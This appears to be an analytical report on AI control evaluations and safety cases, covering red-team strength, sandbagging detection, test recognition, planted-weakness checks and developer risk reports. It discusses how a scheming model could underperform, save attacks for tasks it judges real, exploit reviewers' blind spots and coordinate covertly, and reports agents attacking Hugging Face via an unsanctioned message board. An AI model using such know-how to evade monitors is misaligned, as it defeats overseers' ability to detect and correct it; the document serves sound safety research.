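After the red team finds a strong attack, the blue team normally changes the safeguards to stop it. Suppose the new monitor catches all ten known attacks. Running them again would give a safety score of 100%, but the red team designed those attacks against the old monitor. A new red team that studied the new monitor might find an attack that lowers the safety score to 65%.

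Defences against other kinds of attack have repeatedly failed when attackers adapted to them. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), attackers that adapted to each defence fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences for language models. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads. Against the strongest defences, fixed attacks rarely succeeded, but adaptive ones succeeded up to 50% of the time. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes an image-recognition defence that its developers patched after a researcher broke it. The same researcher then broke the patched version.

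The hypothetical developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) doesn't train its safeguards on the red team's queries, except through the same routine patching it would do in deployment. This is meant to stop the safeguards from overfitting to the red team's strategies. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) suggests limiting how much the blue team learns about successful attacks, but a blue team that knows too little will have trouble fixing anything.

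One compromise is to show the blue team half of the attacks and keep the rest secret. If the new safeguards stop only the attacks the blue team saw, they are too narrow. If they stop all of them, the developer still needs a new red team, because the same people thought of both halves.

### Why a less capable red team might be enough

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* says that the red team must be better than the model at subverting the safeguards, but that there is no known way to demonstrate this reliably. It argues that this may be plausible for now because the red team has four advantages that a deployed model may lack. The red team can try an attack, see why it failed and improve it, study the company's security protocols, use tools that the model doesn't have, and get help from trusted models.

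A red team that is less skilled than the model can make up for much of the difference by trying repeatedly. Suppose that attack ideas have success rates spread evenly between 0% and 80%, and that nobody can tell a good idea from a bad one without trying it. A model that gets one chance will succeed 40% of the time on average. A red team that tries 20 ideas and keeps the best will, on average, find one that succeeds about 76% of the time.

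A more capable model might have ideas with success rates spread between 0% and 100%, but if it chose one at random for its single attempt, it would succeed 50% of the time on average. If it could predict which of 20 ideas was best, its success rate would rise to about 95%. The red team's extra attempts therefore protect the developer only while the model can't predict what the red team learns by trial and error.

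The model may also get more than one attempt if a trusted model quietly replaces its suspicious outputs, although it can't learn from its failures if every task goes to a fresh copy.

A red team with these advantages also needs an incentive to find the worst attack, because finding it may delay a product its employer wants to release. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer hires contractors with relevant credentials, pays them large sums for success and makes sure they own no shares in the company. It also gives them at least as much information and as many resources as the people they are imitating, who are novices trying to misuse an AI assistant. It is much easier to argue that a well-paid specialist is more dangerous than a novice than to argue that the specialist is more dangerous than a frontier model.

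### Models that underperform when asked to attack

Control evaluators can reduce the gap in ability by having the untrusted model write the attacks, but this only works if the model tries its best. Suppose the monitor would catch 40% of the model's best backdoors. When the red team asks for an attack, the model writes clumsier backdoors, and the monitor catches 80% of them. If every uncaught backdoor causes a catastrophe, the evaluators will report that the deployment is 80% safe when it is 40% safe.

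In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluators could spot deliberate underperformance. A red team trained five models, two of which did worse on at least one capability test unless the input contained a password. The other three performed normally but could have odd habits, such as switching languages, that might look suspicious. The evaluators didn't know which models were underperforming.

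The evaluators first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three normal ones. They then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two correctly. Flipping a coin for each model would have given 2.5 correct answers on average.

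Training was much better at removing the underperformance than at identifying it. Training on a single correct example from the relevant test restored the full performance of both underperforming models, but it sometimes improved the normal models too, which made the two kinds harder to tell apart. That matters less to control evaluators, who want to measure the model's full ability and don't necessarily need to know whether it was hiding any.

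Taylor and colleagues warn that models trained to respond to a password may be easier to restore to full performance than models that underperform because of their own goals. Their tests also had clear right answers, and they used too few models to estimate detection rates reliably. The models that Jang and colleagues trained to underperform could resist reinforcement learning.

To use this method in a control evaluation, the red team would need an example of a good attack, which it might not have. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* warns that the training examples should come from a source at least as capable as the model, and that training on one approach can make a model less likely to use a better one. A red team that trained the model on mediocre backdoors might therefore stop it from writing better ones.

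### Models that recognise tests

A scheming model has most reason to underperform when it thinks it is being tested. To measure how well models recognise tests, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use for *EvalDetectBench*. They asked 12 models whether each transcript came from an evaluation, using up to five questions selected for each model.

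Each model's score is how often it would rate a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models. Models released since may well score higher still.

Even imperfect recognition of tests could be enough for a scheming model. Suppose it attacks at full strength only when its confidence that a task is real passes a threshold, set so that it mistakes just 1% of tests for real tasks. If its confidence follows bell curves of equal width for tests and real tasks, a score of 0.89 would let it attack in about 28% of real tasks, and a score of 0.76 in about 9%.

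A model that needs only one action to cause a catastrophe could wait for one of those tasks. In a deployment of 1,000 tasks, it would have about 280 opportunities at the higher score. If diffuse harm were spread evenly across tasks, a model that acted on only 28% of them would do about 28% of the damage it could otherwise do. Test recognition is therefore a greater threat to the measurement of concentrated harm than of diffuse harm.

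Li and colleagues measured whether a model can recognise a test when asked, but not whether it would think about this unprompted or act differently as a result. They treat the scores as an upper limit on awareness, which assumes the models answered honestly. The results also depended on which model wrote the real-use transcripts, and the public data may not resemble any company's traffic.

Some models say, unprompted, that they might be in a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 said this rose from 20% to 80% during training. Counting such remarks would miss a model that noticed the test but didn't mention it.

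### Planting a weakness to test the attack

Researchers who study image classifiers faced a similar problem with adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. If an attack finds no such image, either the classifier is robust or the attack is too weak. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposed the binarization test as a way to check the attack.

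Researchers can test whether an attack on an image classifier is strong enough by running it on a modified classifier that they know can be fooled. For each image, they replace the classifier's final stage with one that sorts images into two classes, and train it so that at least one slightly changed version of the image is certain to fool it. If the attack fails to find such a version, it is too weak to show that the original classifier is robust.

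They applied the test to the published evaluations of 13 defences, requiring an attack to succeed at least 95% of the time. Eleven of the evaluations failed. In one, the attack found the planted weakness only 4% of the time, and the researchers discovered a mistake in the evaluation code. After they corrected it and strengthened the attack, the attack found the weakness every time, and the defence's accuracy under attack fell from the published 60.15% to 1% or less.

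The two evaluations that passed were also flawed. One used a working attack incorrectly in a way that the test couldn't detect. In the other, the planted weaknesses were so easy to find that random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore compare each attack with random guessing, and treat passing the test as necessary but not sufficient. A test can also be so hard that even a good attack may fail.

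For concentrated harm, a referee could secretly change the monitor to miss one kind of backdoor. Suppose this lowered the deployment's true safety from 60% to 10%. If the red team then reported a worst result of 55%, it would have missed the planted weakness, and the evaluators should put little trust in its result for the original monitor. If it reported about 10%, they would know it could find at least that kind of weakness.

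For diffuse harm, the referee could make the weak grader ignore a chosen flaw in research proposals, such as a missing comparison group. Suppose proposals with this flaw have a true score of 5.0 and honest ones 8.5. A red team whose worst proposals scored 8.0 would have found only 0.5 of the 3.5 points of available damage. Because the referee chose the flaw, the evaluators could check for it directly instead of relying on a ground-truth proxy to detect it.

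Neither check would show whether the model was holding back. The referee could test for this by giving the red team a model that attacks badly unless it sees a password, and seeing whether the red team can restore the model's full ability without the password. Taylor and colleagues ran a similar experiment, but their models underperformed on ordinary capability tests rather than on attacks.

A red team that found all 20 planted weaknesses could still be missing up to about 14% of weaknesses of the same kind, at 95% confidence. It could miss a much larger share of weaknesses that the referee hadn't thought of.

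*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) uses planted defects to test its automatic checks. The checks should have rejected all 61 defects, which were of six kinds, but they accepted 14. The revised checks rejected all 14, but those defects had guided the revisions, so the researchers would need a new set to estimate how many others could still get through.

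## Whether the test resembles the deployment

Even a very strong red team attacks only the test deployment that the evaluators built. In the real deployment, an honest model may make dangerous mistakes, and the developer may take days to respond after catching a dangerous action. Some of these differences distort estimates of the probability of catastrophe more, while others distort estimates of expected damage more.

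### Honest models that do dangerous things

In Redwood's first experiment, only a scheming model would submit a backdoor, so catching one backdoor proved that the model was scheming. Griffin and colleagues formalize this as the condition that an honest model takes a dangerous action with probability zero. They define dangerous actions as a minimal set of actions without which the unacceptable outcome could not happen.

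Suppose instead that one in a thousand of an honest model's solutions contains a bug that nobody can tell from a backdoor. If the monitor sends 51% of these solutions to a reviewer, as it did with real backdoors, the reviewer will find at least one such bug in about 40% of 1,000-task deployments of the honest model. A developer who shuts a model down after one catch would shut down the honest model in all of those deployments.

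Griffin and colleagues reply that real catastrophes often require several dangerous actions, and an honest model would rarely make all the necessary mistakes together. In their example, three layers of security protect a model's weights. An honest model that maintains those layers might weaken one by accident, but stealing the weights takes four dangerous actions, one to weaken each layer and one to exploit the gaps. If an honest model has an independent 1% chance of making each mistake, it makes all four once in 100 million attempts on average.

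By the same reasoning, a second catch is much more informative than the first. Suppose the developer starts with a 1% probability that the model is scheming, and a scheming model would be certain to weaken every layer. Finding one weakened layer raises the probability to about 50%, and finding two raises it to 99%. But an honest model that misunderstands something may repeat its mistake in other layers. If it has a 50% chance of doing so in each further layer, two weakened layers raise the probability of scheming only to 67%, and three to 80%.

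Honest mistakes make diffuse harm harder to measure than concentrated harm, because the developer has to compare error rates instead of waiting to catch an action that proves the model is scheming. For concentrated harm, the main danger is that a model that isn't scheming causes a catastrophe. AISI's simulation, in which GPT-6 Astra completed attacks that nobody had assigned, is a good reason to look for this. Evaluators already run the deployment in honest mode, so they can also count unacceptable outcomes in those runs, although rare ones will take many runs to find.

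### Reviewers who make mistakes

As the previous calculations showed, missed backdoors lower the safety score almost in proportion to their number. Griffin and colleagues found that false accusations raise safety up to a point but lower usefulness, and that usefulness falls faster the more the blue team audits. Safety presumably rises because a false accusation in attack mode can end the episode before the model attacks.

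If reviewers wrongly report a backdoor in 1% of harmless solutions and check 20 solutions in each deployment, false alarms will end 18% of honest deployments. A second reviewer could recheck every report with little extra work, since there would be so few, but might also dismiss a report of a real backdoor.

For concentrated harm, evaluators can measure both kinds of error directly because they know which solutions contain backdoors. With diffuse harm, they often don't know which work is bad, so a misjudgement that weakens the safeguard may also distort the score. This makes reviewer error a bigger problem for the diffuse measure.

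Reviewers in a test can also read everything. Anthropic pointed out in its 2024 sketches of hypothetical safety cases that a developer can't inspect transcripts if it has guaranteed its users privacy. A detection rate measured with full access would overstate how much reviewers would detect in those users' conversations. Anthropic's partial answer is that the threats requiring such inspection mostly arise when a company uses the model internally.

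### What happens after a catch

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that a catch ends the episode. If the developer stops the model after only a share *a* of catches, the model carries on after the others, and the formula becomes:

P(catastrophe) = s / (s + aq)

With q = 0.3 and s = 0.2, the probability is 40% if the developer acts on every catch, 45% if it acts on 80% of them and 57% if it acts on half. For diffuse harm, acting on half of the catches doubles the average number of bad actions before the developer stops the model. A late response matters more for concentrated harm, because developers can often repair ordinary damage afterwards.

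Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert points to a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Even if OpenAI meets both targets, a model could keep working for an hour. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

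A faster option is to pause the run without waiting for a person to do it. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI has proposed that a priority alert should notify a person on call and automatically pause the affected run before it leads to harm.

Stopping one model may not be enough. In one of Anthropic's sketches, a developer that catches a model attempting something extremely harmful also stops using closely related models, because they might share its goals. If someone has already stolen the weights, the developer can't monitor or shut down the stolen copy.

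### Stand-ins for the real harm

Evaluators can only test stand-ins for the harms they think of. This matters more for concentrated harm than for diffuse harm, because a scheming model needs only one way to cause it. If the safeguards score 95% against each of five tested harms but would score 50% against an untested sixth, the deployment is at most 50% safe. If there were instead six kinds of diffuse harm, each wasting 1,000 hours, forgetting one would understate the total by only a sixth.

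With diffuse harm, the substitute is more likely to have the wrong scale. If evaluators assume a bug wastes two hours and it really wastes six, the true damage is three times what they report. They would still rank two sets of safeguards correctly if they underestimated the harm from every bug by the same factor. But they might wrongly conclude that the model's work was worth more than the damage.

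The usual reply is to list the threats systematically. The hypothetical developer in Anthropic's control sketch allows the model only in approved settings, and works out how a rogue model could cause a catastrophe in each one. In its own August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims separately that its threat modelling is sufficient, so critics can dispute that claim directly. It has also added scenarios based on real incidents to its alignment tests, though it says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that the testing "still has limits".

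### Tests that pass for real work

Anthropic's control sketch has two versions, one based on monitoring during deployment and one on tests beforehand. In the second version, the developer automatically generates realistic situations in which a malign model might have reason to misbehave. If the model can't distinguish these situations from real high-stakes work, it can't save its misbehaviour for deployment. The developer then argues that if the model had more than an X% chance of doing serious harm in deployment, it would also have more than a Y% chance of misbehaving in the tests.

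Anthropic does not specify X and Y, but an example shows how much the argument requires. The model in this example attacks only when it is confident that a task is real, and it can set its confidence threshold arbitrarily high. The example uses the recognition score of 0.89 and the bell curves from the previous section.

| Share of tests it mistakes for real work | Chance it attacks in at least one of 1,000 tests | Real tasks it would attack, out of 1,000 |
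|---|---|---|
| 1% | Over 99.99% | 280 |
| 0.1% | 63% | 90 |
| 0.01% | 10% | 24 |
| 0.001% | 1% | 6 |

A thousand tests would almost certainly expose the model in the top row. The model in the bottom row would probably pass all of them, and the developer would need 100,000 tests to have a 63% chance of exposing it. In a thousand real tasks, it would still find six opportunities to cause harm, which is plenty for a single catastrophic action but too few to do much diffuse harm. These figures depend on the far tails of the bell curves, where a real model could easily behave differently.

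It is also hard to tell how well a model can recognise a test. The hypothetical developer in the sketch trains a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to separate tests from real work. Anthropic thinks this probably overestimates the model's ability, because the probe may pick up accidental differences that the model would never use. Asking the model to sort the examples with no practice would probably underestimate it.

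### When the tasks or the model change

Griffin and colleagues found that the number of tasks in a deployment had little effect on either score at a fixed false alarm rate, because more tasks came with a larger audit budget. New kinds of task matter more, because the monitor's suspicion scores may no longer separate good work from bad. A safety case is tied to a given context, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, so a new context needs a new argument.

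For diffuse harm, the developer can keep grading random samples of ordinary work and update its estimate as the tasks change. For concentrated harm, grading these samples doesn't reveal when the safety score has gone out of date, and the developer has to run the attacks again to get a new score.

One way to decide when to test again is to set capability thresholds. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a December proposal by OpenAI that companies should demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a threshold. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on other evaluations and on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model might therefore get better at defeating safeguards without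 reaching the next threshold, unless the other evaluations detected the improvement.

### Ten misses in a row

With a 50% detection rate and independent misses, the probability that ten bad actions all go undetected is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If there is instead a 50% chance that the reviewers have a blind spot covering all ten, like the one in the earlier audit example, all ten go undetected 50% of the time. A test that tried one action of each kind would measure a 50% detection rate in both cases.

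Real reviewers are probably somewhere in between, better at spotting some kinds of action than others. In each row below, the detection rate averages 50% across kinds of action. The model chooses one kind at random and uses it throughout.

| Detection rate for a given kind of action | Two escape | Ten escape | A hundred escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 25% | 0.1% | Almost never |
| 40% or 60%, equally likely | 26% | 0.3% | Almost never |
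| 20% or 80%, equally likely | 34% | 5.4% | Almost never |
| Anything from 0% to 100%, equally likely | 33% | 9.1% | 1% |
| 0% or 100%, equally likely | 50% | 50% | 50% |

By trying two actions of each kind, evaluators could discover that misses were correlated. But pairs barely distinguish the third row from the fourth, even though the chance that a hundred actions all escape detection differs greatly between them. Over a long run, that chance depends almost entirely on the kinds of action that reviewers almost never recognise. It would help to test each kind many times and report the worst results alongside the average. A scheming model with information about the reviewers' blind spots would exploit them instead of choosing actions at random, and in the bottom row it would escape detection every time.

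For diffuse harm, correlated misses change how many bad actions the model takes before it is caught. With a 2% audit and 50% recognition, the model commits an average of 100 bad actions, up to and including the first one caught, if misses are independent. If recognition is equally likely to be 20% or 80% for the whole deployment, the average is 156. If it is equally likely to be 0% or 100%, there is a 50% chance that reviewers catch the model, after an average of 50 bad actions, and a 50% chance that they never do. A model that planned 10,000 bad actions would then commit about 5,000 on average, and the damage would grow with the length of the deployment.

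Safeguards can share a weakness too. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes four layers of protection, arranged so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit harm. If three layers each failed 10% of the time, independently of one another, all three would fail at once 0.1% of the time. If a tenth of each layer's failures instead came from a common cause that defeats every layer, such as a compromised server they all rely on, that chance would rise to about 1.1%. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would reduce it only to 1.0%, so the developer would do better to remove the common cause.

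### Copies that act together

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Earlier accounts had suggested that one or two agents were involved, but an investigation by METR, an AI research institute, found that about 700 had taken part over six days. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board.

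If each of those 1,200 agents had had an independent 1% chance of joining the attack, about 12 would have joined, and a number near 700 would have been practically impossible. Either the agents influenced one another or something they had in common made most of them likely to join. In either case, a misbehaviour rate measured on isolated agents could badly underestimate the risk. But the incident isn't good evidence of scheming, because the agents were trying to get past a hacking evaluation. We also can't tell from one incident how often groups of agents will act together.

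Evaluators shouldn't count agents that can communicate as separate trials, because their behavior may be correlated. Statisticians estimate the effective size of a sample of n correlated observations as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between any two of them. With a correlation of only 0.1, 1,200 agents provide about as much information as ten independent ones. An evaluation of these agents should therefore use many separate groups and treat each group as one trial.

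The message board also doesn't fit the setup in AI-Control Games, where the red team has no memory. Griffin and colleagues say their model can include an external memory, but they assume that the blue team can see it. Agents that share notes where the developer isn't looking would have an advantage that the computed safety score leaves out. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it now has teams of its strongest models try to communicate with agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

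A large group is easy to notice, because a random check of 2% of agents would include about 14 of the 700. Stopping the group in time is harder. The one-hour response that OpenAI aimed for the following month would have been far shorter than six days.

### From a conditional score to overall risk

The earlier formula for overall risk covered only scheming models. Harm from models that aren't scheming adds a second term:

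P(harm) = P(scheming) × P(harm | scheming) + P(not scheming) × P(harm | not scheming)

In the table, a model that isn't scheming has a 0.2% chance of accidentally causing a catastrophe, and its ordinary mistakes do 1,000 hours of damage. A scheming model does 7,000 hours of ordinary damage. The two middle columns show the overall risk of catastrophe with strong safeguards and with weak ones.

| Probability that the model is scheming | Catastrophe, if the risk given scheming is 3% | Catastrophe, if it is 20% | Expected ordinary damage |
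|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.23% | 0.40% | 1,060 hours |
| 10% | 0.48% | 2.2% | 1,600 hours |
| 50% | 1.6% | 10.1% | 4,000 hours |

The risk of catastrophe is 7 times as high in the bottom row as in the top row with strong safeguards, and 25 times as high with weak ones. Good safeguards therefore make the total risk less sensitive to a probability that nobody knows how to measure well. In the top row, with strong safeguards, about 87% of the risk comes from models that aren't scheming, so a better score in attack mode would hardly reduce the total.

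Expected damage rises less than fourfold, because honest mistakes already account for so much of it. A developer that is very unsure whether its model is scheming can still estimate the ordinary damage reasonably well, as long as it has measured the honest error rate.

When developers add up the risk across deployments, they also have to count the probability that the model is scheming only once, because if a model is scheming, all its copies probably are. Suppose that probability is 10%, and a scheming model has an independent 3% chance of causing a catastrophe in each of 100 deployments. It would then have a 95% chance of causing at least one, so the overall risk from scheming is 9.5%. Multiplying 10% by 3% first gives a risk of 0.3% per deployment, and treating those risks as independent gives a total of 26%, which is much too high.

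### What developers publish

Developers have mostly described these risks in words rather than numbers. In its 2024 sketches, Anthropic said a safety case should ideally support a bound on the probability of catastrophe, but it did not give one because the evidence didn't exist yet. It sketched three arguments, based on reading the model's internal activity, on control, and on the incentives that training creates, and thought none of them fully succeeded.

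Anthropic has published reports on the risk of sabotage by its models since 2025. The *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 starts with experience with earlier models, then covers the results of an alignment assessment and whether the model could have undermined that assessment. These arguments mainly concern how likely the model is to be misaligned, whereas a control evaluation assumes that it is.

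In August 2026, Anthropic's broader *Risk Report* divided the routes to catastrophe in a way that partly matches concentrated and diffuse harm. It makes four separate claims about misalignment that is already known or appears only in some contexts.

| Route to catastrophic harm | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|
| Reversible threats from internal use, other than diffuse sandbagging | Likely to be mitigated |
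| Diffuse sandbagging | Likely to be mitigated |
| Irreversible threats from internal use | Likely to be mitigated |
| External use | Unlikely compared with internal use, and somewhat likely to be mitigated |

It makes sense to give diffuse sandbagging its own claim, because a developer could block every irreversible action and still lose a great deal to poor work. But using the same phrase for three routes makes them hard to compare, since mitigating an irreversible threat presumably means preventing it, while mitigating sandbagging might only mean reducing the harm it does.

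The same report says that unknown, severe misalignment pervading a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that catastrophic harm from it is somewhat likely to be mitigated. A reader who took these phrases to mean a 1% chance of misalignment and a 20% chance that mitigation fails would calculate a risk of 0.2%. Another might reasonably read them as 5% and 45% and get 2.25%, more than ten times as much. Anthropic also lists as limitations that its models may have stronger covert capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes.

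Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". The July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the alignment risk of another model, Claude Fable 5, as "very low". A low overall risk could come from good safeguards, a model that probably isn't misaligned, or both, so neither rating is a safety score. The September rating relies on the August report, which Anthropic published before it released Opus 5.5. Relying on that report is reasonable only if Opus 5.5 resembles the models it assessed. Anthropic puts Opus 5.5's AI research abilities at or slightly above those of Claude Mythos 5.1.

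In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It aspired to documentation that would amount to a safety case, but acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard. It also asked developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set thresholds at which a run can't proceed. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

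A Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* by 卜, describes how OpenAI wants companies to challenge these arguments. Another employee looks for flaws in the safety case, independently assesses the risk, and writes a dissent report that the training team has to respond to. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. The company should also have a plan ready to pause every run that depends on the case if somebody later finds a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new security vulnerability.
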